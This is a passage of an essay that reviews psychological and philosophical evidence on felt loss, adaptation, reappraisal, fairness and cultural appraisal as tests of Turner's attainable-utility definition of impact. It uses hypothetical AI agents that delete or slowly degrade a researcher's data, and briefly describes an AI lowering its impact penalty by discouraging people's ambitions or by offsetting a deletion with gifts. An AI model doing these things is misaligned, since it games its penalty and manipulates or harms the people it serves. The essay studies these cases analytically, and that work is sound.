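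These results are good evidence that people react to changes in their prospects. A person's prospects improve when they take a good gamble and change again when they see the outcome, and happiness followed both changes. This is close to Turner's suggestion in *The Gears of Impact* that felt impact corresponds to a prediction error. However, if happiness depended only on the size of the change, the two weights would be equal. A payoff of £0 would then have no overall effect in either gamble, because the expected value and the prediction error always add up to the payoff. In all four experiments, prediction errors had the larger weight, so disappointment at missing the £2 outweighed the earlier pleasure of having a chance at it.

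This makes felt impact easy to manipulate. Rutledge and colleagues calculated that passengers should be happier overall about a one-hour flight delay if the airline had first warned them of a 50% chance of a six-hour one. With the same weights, and counting each hour as one unit, the warning lowers happiness by 4 × 3 = 12 points, and learning that the delay is only one hour then raises it by 7 × 2 = 14, a net gain of 2. An unannounced one-hour delay would lower happiness by 7, though the passengers arrive an hour late either way. The researchers did not test this on real travelers, but a company that wanted a loss to seem small could use the same trick.

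In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) found an important exception. Seventy-five people bet on races between two cars and had to learn which car won more often. The prize for each race was random and unrelated to either car's chance of winning. Happiness depended on how surprising a win or loss was, and the size of the prize hardly mattered. People who bet on a car with an 80% chance of winning and lost felt about as bad whether the prize was large or small.

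Attainable utility predicts that the larger prize should matter more, but people's ratings barely reflected the prize's value. This may be because players also learn from a win how good the car is, which affects every later race, while they can't predict the next prize from the size of the last. That wouldn't fully explain the ratings, though, because the prize was worth something in itself.

People also differ in how strongly they react. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, gave a similar gambling task to 1,142 people and again found that prediction errors had a larger weight than expected value. People who scored higher on symptoms specific to depression reacted less to prediction errors. Those who scored higher on symptoms specific to anxiety reacted slightly more, although this was clear only in several samples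 combined. If this holds outside gambling games, people's reactions may understate a loss when they are depressed and exaggerate it when they are anxious.

Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) studied comparison with others in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, in which 47 people played some gambles alongside a partner. Both players faced the same odds, but one could win while the other lost. People were less happy when the outcomes differed, whether they had done better or worse than their partner. The partner's winnings did not affect a player's own earnings, so a definition based on money alone would predict no reaction.

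Turner's definition allows for other goals, and there is some evidence that the participants had them. Those who were happier when their partner won gave away 30% of their money in a separate game, compared with 10% for the others. Perhaps they wanted their partner to do well. Envy is harder to explain this way, unless having more than other people also counts as a goal. Adding the partner's results to the equation raised the share of variation it explained only from 39% to 44%, so people's own results mattered far more.

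Comparison may have larger effects over a lifetime than in a short game. In a passage Senik quotes, the economist Richard Easterlin argued that raising everyone's income does not make everyone happier, because the standard by which people judge their lives rises just as fast. On that view, a society could become able to achieve much more without anyone feeling better off.

### Adaptation and mistaken forecasts

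If people keep updating their expectations, they should get used to a lasting change. A person who has come to expect less no longer gets a bad surprise each day. Psychologists call this process hedonic adaptation. According to the strongest form of the theory, everyone eventually returns to a personal set point of happiness.

In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) studied how people adapt to life events and how well they foresee that adaptation. They used a German survey that interviews the same people every year. From 1991 to 2004, participants rated their current life satisfaction on an eleven-point scale and predicted what it would be in five years. The table compares their answers after an event with their usual level more than three years before it. The forecast is the one they made in the first year after the event. Asterisks mark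 figures that are not statistically significant at the 5% level. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Event | First year | After 5–6 years | Forecast for five years ahead | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | −1.24 | 0.02* | −0.62 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.16 | −0.38 | −0.21 |
| Unemployment after a plant closure | −1.08 | −0.14* | −0.63 | −0.49 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.20* |

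Widowed people returned to their earlier level of satisfaction after about three years. Unemployed people recovered most of the way and disabled people only about halfway, even counting those who found work or regained their health.

Other studies of the German data broadly agree. Clark, Diener and colleagues could not rule out complete adaptation to widowhood, divorce or a layoff, but found little adaptation to unemployment among men. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), a 15-year study of more than 24,000 people, found that on average satisfaction did not fully recover even after people found new jobs. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes Ed Diener and colleagues' conclusion that people do not fully adapt to unemployment or severe disability "even after many years."

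Satisfaction therefore partly reflects lost ability, since it tends to stay low when people still cannot work or move as they did. But a widow whose satisfaction has recovered has not regained the life she had planned with her husband. She may have found other things to live for, or she may want him back as much as ever but think about it less often. Satisfaction ratings do not distinguish between these possibilities.

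Some of the recovery may also be an illusion. A person who rates their life 7 both before and after an illness may have lowered their idea of what a 7 is. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* argues that researchers may have overestimated adaptation for this reason. Of 1,127 people whose plots of their satisfaction over ten years had the ups and downs needed to test for adaptation, only 147 met even a very loose definition of it.

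Life satisfaction also differs from how people feel during an ordinary day. In the meta-analysis *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) found that most events had stronger and more consistent effects on people's judgments of their lives than on their emotions. *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* reports that entering unemployment had no immediate effect on the emotions measured. An experimenter who asks newly unemployed people how they feel right now might therefore miss a loss they would report if asked about their lives.

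People are also poor at predicting their own adaptation. In the first year after losing a spouse, people foresaw only about half of their eventual recovery. Disabled people foresaw a little under half, and unemployed people about two-thirds. People may underestimate how well they cope with setbacks, or they may be thinking so much about the loss when they make the forecast that they do not realize how much else will occupy them in five years.

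In many earlier studies, researchers asked people how a particular event would affect them, and the question may have led them to exaggerate the event's importance. Odermatt and Stutzer avoided this problem because their data came from survey questions about life in general. They also looked separately at people who were still widowed or disabled five years later and found errors of similar size, so failure to foresee remarriage or recovery does not fully explain the errors. However, some people may have based their forecast on the answer they had just given about the present. Others may have been reluctant to tell an interviewer, soon after their spouse's death, that they expected to be happy again.

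People can forecast their feelings poorly without overestimating what they have lost. A widow who expects to be miserable in five years may be wrong about her mood but right about everything her husband's death has taken from her. Her feelings in five years will also be poor evidence of how much she lost.

### Gradual losses

If people react mainly to recent changes, a large loss should be much harder to feel when it happens in small steps. Suppose a researcher's prospects on a long project are worth 90 points. In one case, an AI agent deletes her data and her prospects fall to 50 at once. In the other, it files her data a little less usefully each week, and her prospects fall by half a point a week for 80 weeks, also ending at 50.

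Suppose that each loss lowers her mood by its full size at first, and that 61% of the remaining effect carries over from each week to the next. The 61% is the average forgetting factor in the gambling experiment, where choices were only seconds apart, so it is only an illustration here.

| Week | Prospects after sudden loss | Effect on mood | Prospects during gradual loss | Effect on mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
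| 1 | 50 | −40.0 | 89.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 50 | −3.4 | 87.0 | −1.2 |
| 80 | 50 | 0.0 | 50.0 | −1.3 |

The gradual loss never lowers her mood by more than 1.3 points. If she notices every half point, the bad feeling still adds up to the same total, because she is slightly unhappy for more than a year and a half. But she may not notice changes of less than one point, and then she feels nothing. Even if she does notice, she may come to expect the weekly decline, and it will bother her less. The same thing could happen to someone who slowly loses a skill by leaving the work to an AI system.

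A formal measure of her attainable utility would not have this problem. Eighty half-point losses add up to 40 points even with a stepwise baseline, provided the measure records changes too small for her to notice. She could also discover the loss by comparing her present work with what she could do 18 months earlier, but nothing in any single week gives her a reason to do so.

### Feeling better by thinking differently

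Some people try to reduce their distress through reappraisal, a form of emotion-focused coping, instead of waiting for it to fade. They think about a situation differently in order to feel differently about it. Uusberg, Taxer and colleagues (2019) describe an appraisal as a comparison between how a person sees a situation and what the person wants. A person can therefore change an appraisal by changing how they see the situation (reconstrual) or which goals they compare it with (repurposing).

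Both can be illustrated with the researcher's loss of 40, which comes from a fall of 0.4 in her chance of meeting a deadline worth 100. She might tell herself that her replacement data will be better than she first thought, so that her chance of meeting the deadline is 0.7, not 0.5. Her perceived loss is then 20. If she is right, she has corrected a mistake about her prospects, but if she is wrong, her actual loss is still 40. Or she might decide that this deadline matters much less than the rest of her career and is worth only 25. The same fall in her chances then counts as a loss of 10, although measured against her original goal she has still lost 40.

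Reconstrual is easier when the facts are open to several interpretations, and repurposing is easier when the situation could serve other goals. For example, a researcher who does not yet know how much data she has lost can reconstrue the loss more easily than one who has seen that the folder is empty.

Reappraisal often fails. In a review, Ford and Troy (2019) report that between a third and a half of participants in some laboratory studies felt worse when they tried it than when they reacted naturally. In a diary study, nearly half of the people who tried it on their most stressful event of the day rated their success below the midpoint of the scale. Reappraisal works less well against intense stress, and some people are less skilled at it.

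Successful reappraisal can also do harm, because unpleasant emotions often prompt people to do something useful. Ford and Troy cite experiments in which people who calmed their anger during an economic game accepted more unfair offers, and people who reduced their fear took greater risks. They also report that among people whose problems were relatively controllable, those who were better at reappraisal had worse psychological health. Much of the evidence on long-term health is correlational, so poor health may also make reappraisal harder. But the experiments show fairly directly that feeling better can lead people to act against their own interests.

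Suppose the researcher's university keeps deleted files for 30 days. If she stays upset, she will probably ask the technicians about them, and her loss will be only 5. If she persuades herself that the data never mattered, she may let the 30 days pass and lose 40. Calm helped her in the earlier example because panic might have stopped her from using the backup. Here it leaves her worse off by her original goal, since the change of mind that reduces her felt impact also makes the loss permanent.

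Hope can hinder adaptation. In 2009, Dylan Smith, George Loewenstein and colleagues compared people with permanent colostomies (openings in the abdomen for waste) with people whose doctors expected to reverse the operation. Over the following months, the first group became more satisfied with their lives relative to the second, perhaps because the second group were still waiting to get their old lives back.

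### Adaptive preferences

The fox in Aesop's fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they were probably sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for cases like this, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have. He thought this usually happened without their realizing it, as a way to relieve frustration. He argued that it undermines theories that define a good society as one that satisfies people's wants. If people want very little because they are poor, their wants are easy to satisfy, but that doesn't mean they are well off.

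The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people who live with severe deprivation for years may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and give up wishing for more, because constant longing would be unbearable. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen thought the widows had learned to accept a deprived life as normal, not that they were healthier. He proposed judging how well people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life, rather than by their happiness or desires.

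This is similar to measuring attainable utility, but Turner's formula also requires a goal, and adaptive preferences make it hard to choose one. Suppose the researcher misses her deadline, leaves research and becomes a schoolteacher. Three years later, she would value meeting such a deadline at 10 instead of 100. The deletion lowered her chances of meeting the deadline, which is a loss of 40 by her old goals but only 4 by her present ones.

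Measuring harm only by a person's present goals gives the wrong answer in Sen's cases. Anyone who takes something from people could reduce the measured harm by teaching them not to want it. An AI system with a penalty based on people's current goals could lower its penalty by discouraging ambitions that it was going to frustrate. Using the goals people had before the event removes that incentive.

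However, the teacher may reasonably object if someone insists that she is still 40 points worse off. She may have thought hard about what she wanted and be glad that she left research. Elster allowed for this by distinguishing the fox's unconscious change of mind from deliberately learning to want what is possible. The philosopher Donald Bruckner went further in 2009, arguing that even a preference that began as an adaptation can give a person good reasons to act on it if they would endorse it on reflection.

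The objection is especially strong in the case of disability. Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they would not want to change them. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that nobody can dismiss this as an adaptive preference without first assuming that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute. Most people's goals depend on what has been available to them, and we do not usually treat a contented person's goals as suspect just because a different life would have produced different ones. A careless injury can still be harmful, because a person who is glad of the life they have now may have lost, when they were injured, the ability to do things they cared about.

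One way to distinguish resignation from endorsement is to ask whether the person would take the lost option if it were available again. If the teacher would return to research, she probably adopted her new goals largely because she couldn't. If she would refuse, that is some evidence that she has changed her mind, though she might refuse only because her skills are out of date or because she couldn't face another failure. The test works even less well for Sen's widows, some of whom had perhaps never known good health and could not easily say whether they wanted it.

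## Blame, fairness and norms

A person's first reaction to a loss depends partly on how the loss came about. Appraisal theorists distinguish several judgments about this. Accountability is the judgment of whether oneself, somebody else or circumstances caused the event. Intentionality is the judgment of whether the person who caused it meant to do so. People also judge whether the event was fair and whether it broke a norm, which may be a rule of their society or a standard of their own. An event can break a norm without being unfair in the ordinary sense. For example, a colleague who secretly reads a researcher's diary breaks a norm, though nobody has received more or less than their share of anything.

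Turner's formula includes none of these judgments. Suppose an AI agent deletes the researcher's only copy of her data, and her attainable utility falls from 90 to 50. This would be an accident if an unforeseeable disk fault sent the agent's command to the wrong folder. It would be negligence if an administrator ran the agent on the live drive without first testing it on a copy, although the manual advised doing so. It would be deliberate if a colleague who wanted the space told the agent to delete the data, knowing it was hers. The impact is a loss of 40 in each case, but she would probably be much angrier with the colleague than about the disk fault. The textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* gives a similar example, in which a driver is angry if someone hits their car on purpose but may be only sad or disappointed if it was an accident.

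Part of the difference may come from what she expects to happen next. If there is a 20% chance that the colleague will destroy equally valuable data from her next project, her expected loss rises by 8 points to 48. Turner's definition can explain this part of the difference. To test whether blame itself matters, an experimenter has to rule out any repetition, for example by having the colleague leave the university that afternoon.

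### Ratings of responsibility and fairness

The meta-analysis by Yeo and Ong covers all of these judgments. The table lists responsibility and fairness alongside goal congruence, with the number of studies in parentheses and an asterisk marking correlations that are not statistically significant.

| Emotion | Others responsible | Self responsible | Fairness | Goal congruence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
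| Anger | .37 (49) | .05* (25) | −.39 (31) | −.31 (21) |
| Guilt | −.01* (16) | .41 (21) | −.07 (11) | −.29 (6) |
| Sadness | .11 (15) | .14 (13) | −.45 (1) | −.31 (9) |
| Fear | .07* (12) | .22 (11) | −.20 (9) | −.11* (8) |
| Joy | .01* (8) | .20 (6) | .55 (7) | .56 (12) |

People felt angrier when they held others responsible and guiltier when they held themselves responsible. This is compatible with Turner's claim, which is about how strong a reaction is, not which emotion it is.

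Fairness correlates slightly more strongly with anger than goal congruence does, though the confidence intervals overlap, and the two correlate almost equally with joy. But people tend to call an outcome fair when they like it, so ratings of fairness may partly measure goal congruence. Some questionnaires also include items on how far people felt "cheated or wronged," which is close to asking whether they were angry. As with fairness, people in six studies were less angry when the situation fit social norms (−.29).

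Kuppens and colleagues put several of these judgments into one statistical model, which helps separate their effects. In their second study, 100 university students each described three unpleasant situations and rated them. Unfairness predicted anger (a coefficient of 0.29), and so did holding someone else responsible (0.15). Obstacles to the students' goals predicted sadness but not anger (−0.12, not significant). This is some evidence against a theory that explains anger through goals alone, but the study asked only for unpleasant situations. Most of those probably involved some frustrated goal, so the ratings of obstacles had less variation with which to predict anger. When the students described their emotions in their own words, obstacles had a small link with anger.

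The same researchers also calculated how close each judgment came to being necessary for anger:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{P(\text{judgment} \mid \text{anger}) - P(\text{judgment})}{1 - P(\text{judgment})}$$

The necessity index is 1 if the judgment is always present when people are angry, and 0 if it is no more common when they are angry than in unpleasant situations generally. For example, if unfairness were present in 50% of unpleasant situations and 70% of those that made people angry, its necessity would be 0.4. A matching index measures how close a judgment comes to being sufficient for anger. In the first study, with 110 high school students, the values generally did not exceed 0.4. One student was angry but not frustrated when friends started a quarrel with an ex-boyfriend at a party.

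The second study did support a weaker claim, that people feel anger only when at least one of the five components the researchers asked about is present. These were an obstacle, someone else's responsibility, unfairness, control and a wish to express opposition. Nobody reported anger when all five were absent, but the list is so broad that few unpleasant events would lack them all.

### Harm on purpose

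The meta-analysis found no significant correlation between intentionality and anger (.08), which is surprising given how much people seem to care whether someone meant to hurt them. But only three studies measured intentionality, and the confidence interval runs from −.20 to .34, so a moderate correlation is still possible. Yeo and Ong's category also includes events that people intentionally brought about themselves, which they have little reason to be angry about.

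Experiments that vary only the intention provide clearer evidence. In 2008, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner gave people electric shocks that a partner had either chosen for them or assigned by mistake while trying to choose a harmless task. The shocks were equally strong, but people rated the deliberate ones as more painful. They also got used to the accidental shocks but not to the deliberate ones. The study had fewer than 50 participants, but unlike most studies of blame, it measured the reactions of the people who were harmed.

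People can overestimate harm when they believe it was intended, even if they have the figures in front of them. In 2013, Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske showed people a list of the costs of a water shortage and asked them to estimate the total. People who believed that someone had deliberately diverted the water overestimated it, while those who blamed the weather were about right. The question had a correct answer, so the overestimate was an error rather than a disagreement about values. An investigator who asks witnesses how much damage an AI system did may get higher estimates from those who think somebody misused it.

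### Giving up money over unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept $1 out of $10, because the alternative is nothing. But people refuse offers below about 20% of the total roughly half the time.

*The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues, 2003) compared offers from people with offers from a computer. Nineteen players in a brain scanner decided whether to accept splits of $10. The researchers had set all the offers in advance, and those attributed to the computer were as generous as those attributed to people. Players refused offers of $1 or $2 more often when they thought a person had made them. The anterior insula, an area linked to emotions such as disgust,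 was more active when offers were unfair, especially when the player went on to refuse. The insula is active in many other states too, so the scans are less informative than the choices.

However, refusing a computer's offer harms no one else, so the players may have seen no point in punishing a machine. In an earlier experiment that avoids this problem, Sally Blount asked people for the smallest share they would accept when another participant would receive the rest. They would accept much less if a random device had set the split than if the other participant had proposed it, even though the other participant stood to gain just as much.

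In 2003, Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested an offer of 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the other player, and varied what the proposer could have offered instead. When the alternative was an even split, 44% of players refused the offer. When the proposer had no choice, 18% refused, and when the only alternative was to keep all 10 points, 9% did. The players faced the same two options each time, so a definition of impact based on earnings can't account for the difference. They were apparently reacting to what the offer showed about the proposer.

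### Counting fairness as a goal

A defender of Turner's definition could reply that it doesn't limit goals to money or deadlines. People also want to be treated fairly and with respect, and an insulting offer makes those goals harder to achieve. If being treated with respect is worth 15 points to the researcher, she loses 55 points from the colleague's deliberate deletion instead of 40.

Some evidence suggests that fairness behaves like an ordinary goal, because people give it up when it would cost them enough money. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran ultimatum games in northeast India in which the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of work. At those stakes, players accepted almost all offers, even very unequal ones.

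The reply can also lead to precise predictions if someone states the goal in advance. In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike having less than others. Leaving out a smaller term for having more, their formula is

$$U = x_{\text{own}} - \alpha \max(x_{\text{other}} - x_{\text{own}},\ 0)$$

Here $x_{\text{own}}$ and $x_{\text{other}}$ are the two players' earnings, and $\alpha$ is how much the person minds being behind. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, accepting 2 points when the other player gets 8 is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6, or −1. Refusing leaves both players with 0, so this person should refuse.

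The impunity game differs only in that the proposer keeps the 8 points whatever the other player does. Refusing is now worth 0 − 0.5 × 8, or −4, so the person should accept. Yet Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found in 2009 that 30% to 40% of players refused unfair offers in this game, compared with 60% to 70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. About as many refused when the proposer would never find out, so not all of them were trying to send a message.

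Fehr and Schmidt's formula therefore doesn't explain these players' choices, or why Blount's participants accepted less from a random device. A defender can add another goal, such as keeping one's self-respect by not taking part in an insult, and the players may well have wanted that. But the defender has added this goal because the previous one did not fit.

Without some limit on the goals we can attribute to a person, no evidence could count against the definition. Suppose $g(e)$ is how bad any event $e$ feels to a particular person. We can always invent a set of goals whose attainable utility falls by exactly $g(e)$ when $e$ happens. If the researcher minds deliberate deletion more than an accident, we can say that she values respect, and if she minds the accident more, we can say that she hates senseless losses. The claim would then be a tautology, as Turner admitted, and a perfect fit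 with people's feelings would be no evidence for it.

The definition is most informative when researchers measure people's goals separately from the reactions those goals are supposed to explain. For instance, an experimenter could measure how much money people will give up to avoid unfair treatment in one setting, use that to set the value of fairness, and then predict how serious a deliberate loss will seem in another. The prediction is worth testing because it might fail. A version of the definition limited to practical goals, such as money and deadlines, can also be tested, and the ultimatum games suggest that it fails as an account of everything that matters to people.

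### What the wider definition costs a designer

The rewards in Turner's formula depend only on the agent's current situation, and after the deletion the drive looks the same whether a colleague or a disk fault was to blame. To score these cases differently, a designer would have to include the drive's history and everyone's intentions in the description of the situation. This is mathematically possible, but an AI system would then have to work out why people did what they did before it could calculate its penalty.

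It would also need an account of what counts as fair. Measuring changes in ability is attractive partly because a designer does not have to list in advance everything an AI system might do wrong. If fair treatment is one of the goals, the designer needs much of that list after all, to define what is fair. People also disagree about fairness, and views about what is immoral differ across cultures.

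Some goals should probably not count. If the researcher's rival wants her to fail, an agent that restores her data makes his goal harder to achieve, but few people would say it harmed him. The economist John Harsanyi proposed excluding antisocial preferences, such as malice and envy, from any calculation of the common good. A designer could do the same, but would then be deciding what counts as harm partly on moral grounds, and the definition doesn't specify which ones.

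### Outrage at algorithms

If the measure includes people's sense of being wronged, it will also matter who or what wronged them. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women. Some read that a human resources specialist had rated women lower than men at the first stage of hiring, and others read that an algorithm had. The story was based on a recruiting tool that Amazon developed and then abandoned.

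In the main test of outrage, with 770 people, average outrage was 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced (59 compared with 75), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. However, the researchers measured outrage and perceived prejudice in the same questionnaire, so people might have judged the specialist to be prejudiced because they were already outraged.

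The researchers first tested 240 people, found no significant difference in outrage, and then registered a plan to enlarge the sample. That would be a reason to doubt the result on its own, but five further experiments on race, age and gender discrimination also found less outrage at discrimination by algorithms. The gaps ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations, and the smallest came from the largest sample, about 1,500 people in the UK. The eight main experiments had more than 3,900 participants in total, according to the press release *People less outraged by gender discrimination caused by algorithms* (2022). People were also less willing to hold the company legally liable when an algorithm discriminated, and they gave it less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

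*Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern for discrimination by education, age and gender. The study measured people's moral judgments, their emotions and what they were inclined to do about the discrimination. For age discrimination, the average score for moral emotion was 5.44 when a human was responsible and 4.26 when an AI system was. The scores for moral judgment differed much less, at 5.18 and 4.73. People apparently recognized the AI system's decision as wrong but felt less strongly about it than about a human's.

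Hu and colleagues attributed the weaker reactions to people's belief that AI systems are less able to act for themselves and to have experiences. These two beliefs correlated at .83, so it is hard to say which mattered. The reactions grew stronger when the researchers both made the AI system seem more human and adjusted people's expectations of it.

Outrage differs from holding an organization responsible, and the evidence on responsibility is mixed. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, ran an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. They held a public body more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if it had obtained it from outside. Perhaps people expect more of governments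 than of companies, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

The participants in these experiments were mostly reading about strangers, so their answers do not show how serious the discrimination would seem to the women who applied. Still, the answers give a reason not to measure harm by outrage. Suppose a biased rating lowers a woman's chance of getting a job worth 100 points to her from 0.3 to 0.1. She loses 20 points whether the rating came from a person or an algorithm. If we measured harm by outrage, the company could make it look smaller by replacing its specialist with software, though just as many women would miss out on jobs. Attainable utility does better here because it ignores the motive.

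### Wrongs that leave abilities intact

Ignoring the motive works less well when someone wrongs a person without taking anything from them. Suppose that while tidying the drive, the agent copies the researcher's private messages to an administrator. He reads them out of curiosity, tells nobody, deletes the copy and never treats her differently, and she never finds out. Her attainable utility is still 90 and her felt impact is zero, but most people would say he wronged her.

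One reply is that surveillance is dangerous, because the administrator might have leaked the messages or used them against her. That risk is a good reason to count most real surveillance as a loss of expected utility, but it doesn't explain why reading the messages seems wrong even if we know that nothing came of it. Another reply is that the researcher wanted her messages to stay private, and now they aren't, whether or not she knows it. But this again treats a kind of respect as a goal. It also brings back the problem of adaptive preferences, because it implies that the administrator would have done her little or no harm if she had given up on privacy after years of being watched at work.

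One could also accept that she was not harmed but say that he wronged her. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who enters someone's house while they are out, naps in their bed and leaves no trace. Ripstein thinks the stranger has done wrong without doing harm, because he used something that was not his to use. A defender of the normative claim can agree and say the definition covers only harm. But then a system that minimizes harm may still treat people in ways they can rightly object to.

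The same is true of some discrimination. A company might give a woman a low rating because of her sex and then cancel the job before hiring anyone. She has lost nothing, since no applicant could have got the job, but she has a complaint against the company that the other rejected applicants do not.

Other philosophers define harm itself without comparing how well people can achieve their goals. On a hedonist view, harming someone means giving them more suffering or less pleasure, so the administrator did no harm. On an objective-list view, some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them, and harm means losing one of these. A philosopher who puts privacy on the list can say the researcher lost something even if she never cared about privacy.

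Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that harm does not require a person to be worse off overall. In her example, a rich man drops gold bars worth $5 million each from a plane as gifts to the people below. One bar breaks a man's arm. He keeps the gold and is glad, on balance, that it happened. His attainable utility has risen sharply, so Turner's formula records a large gain. Shiffrin thinks the man was still harmed, because a broken arm is a bad condition to be in. She also thinks he has a complaint, because nobody asked him. Under any measure that adds up gains and losses, an AI system could delete someone's work without asking and cancel the penalty by giving them something they valued more.

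Philip Pettit, who writes about political freedom, argues that power can make people unfree even if nobody uses it. A slave with a kind master may be able to do everything they want, but Pettit denies that they are free, because they can do it only as long as the master allows it. Suppose the administrator could erase the researcher's work at any moment but certainly never will. Her attainable utility is the same as if he had no such power. In practice nobody can be certain he won't use it, so his power lowers her expected utility a little. But on Pettit's view the main objection is that she depends on his goodwill, which would be objectionable even if there were no risk.

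## Evidence across cultures

Turner allowed that his conclusions might hold only for people like him, and most participants in the studies discussed so far were North American or European. Suppose AI agents delete equally useful data belonging to a researcher in Toronto and another in Osaka. A psychologist might ask three separate questions. The first is whether both researchers make the same kinds of judgment, such as whether the loss hinders their goals and who caused it. The second is whether they feel the same emotion when they make the same judgments. The third is whether they judge this particular loss alike.

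Turner's descriptive claim holds only if people everywhere notice how events affect their goals and react more strongly when the effect seems larger. People can still judge the same event differently or feel different emotions about it. If the researcher in Osaka cares far more about her deadline, Turner would expect the loss to seem bigger to her.

Many appraisal theorists think that people in different cultures may judge the same event differently, but that the same judgment leads to the same emotion everywhere. Ellsworth and Scherer, in *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, call this the hypothesis of universal contingencies. In their example, people in some cultures may feel revulsion at the sight of a woman in shorts, and people in others at the sight of someone whipping her for wearing them. The hypothesis becomes impossible to disprove if researchers treat every difference in emotion as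 proof of a difference in judgment, so they have to measure judgments and emotions separately.

### Emotional memories from 37 countries

Scherer's *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal* (1997) analyzed answers that his colleagues had collected from 2,921 university students in 37 countries between 1984 and 1992. Each student recalled recent experiences of joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt, and answered eight questions about how they had judged each event. One question was whether the event had helped or hindered their plans and aims, with "it didn't matter" as the middle answer. This is close to asking whether their attainable utility had risen or fallen, though not by how much.

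Scherer grouped the countries into six regions and compared the average pattern of judgments for each emotion. The mean correlation between regions was .80. It was highest for joy (.99) and lowest for disgust (.61), with anger at .87. Latin America and Africa had lower average correlations with the other regions (.71) than Europe, Asia and the English-speaking New World did (.85).

High correlations between averages can hide much individual variation. When Scherer used seven of the judgments to predict which emotion a student had been recalling, he was right 39% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. He was right for 86% of the joyful events but did no better than chance for the frightening ones. The correlations also depend only on the shape of a pattern, so they would not have changed if students in one region had scored every judgment higher by the same amount.

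The table gives scores for two of the judgments in the two most unusual regions. A score of 0 is roughly the average for all emotions and countries, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Emotion | Hindered goals: Latin America | All countries | Africa | Immoral: Latin America | All countries | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | −1.23 | −1.18 | −1.28 | −0.76 | −0.63 | −0.62 |
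| Fear | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.15 | −0.33 | −0.05 | 0.34 |
| Anger | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Sadness | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.42 | −0.12 | 0.42 |
| Disgust | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.10 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Shame | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Guilt | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | −0.10 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Ratings of how far an event hindered the students' goals varied much more by emotion than by region. Joy scored at least 1.3 points below every unpleasant emotion, while the average for the six unpleasant emotions was only about 0.1 higher in Africa than in Latin America. For immorality, that average was about 0.7 higher in Africa, a larger difference than between any two unpleasant emotions in the whole sample. African students rated the events that made them sad as more immoral than Latin American students rated the events that made them angry.

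In a companion paper, *The Role of Culture in Emotion-Antecedent Appraisal*, Scherer (1997) reported that African students also tended to see events as more unfair and more externally caused. The textbook chapter *Component Process Model* mentions the view that simple judgments, such as pleasantness, evolved early and may be universal, while judgments of morality and responsibility are more recent and vary across cultures. Another possible explanation is the wording of the morality question, which asked whether the students' acquaintances would consider the behavior improper or immoral. A student with strict acquaintances could score high without personally disapproving of the behavior.

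The results on goals support Turner's view, but an average of 23% of answers to the question about goals were "not applicable," compared with under 6% for the question about pleasantness. Some students may not have remembered, but others may not have thought of the event in terms of goals.

The other problem is fear. According to the textbook chapter *Fear*, which reproduces Scherer's averages, frightening events scored 2.88 out of 3 for unpleasantness but only 2.32 for hindering goals, where 2 meant the event didn't matter. Turner can explain this if many of the dangers passed. A cyclist who nearly gets hit by a truck has terrible prospects for a second or two, but may truthfully say afterward that it didn't affect their plans.

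### Comparisons of fewer countries

In 1992, Robert Mauro, Kaori Sato and John Tucker compared students in the United States, Japan, Hong Kong and China, using 28 questions about 14 emotions. They found few differences in judgments of pleasantness, certainty, coping potential and goal congruence. The groups differed more in their judgments of control, responsibility and the effort they expected to need. These results are broadly favorable to Turner's definition, which relies most on goal congruence.

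Ira Roseman and colleagues' 1995 comparison of Indian and American students bears more directly on felt impact because it concerned the strength of emotions. The students recalled experiences of sadness, fear and anger. The Indian students reported less intense emotions overall and saw the events as conflicting less with what they wanted. This difference in judgment statistically accounted for the difference in intensity, as we would expect if people in both countries react to setbacks in the same way but differ in how much of a setback they see in an event. However, the Indian students may also have chosen milder events, or judged the events more favorably because they felt calmer about them.

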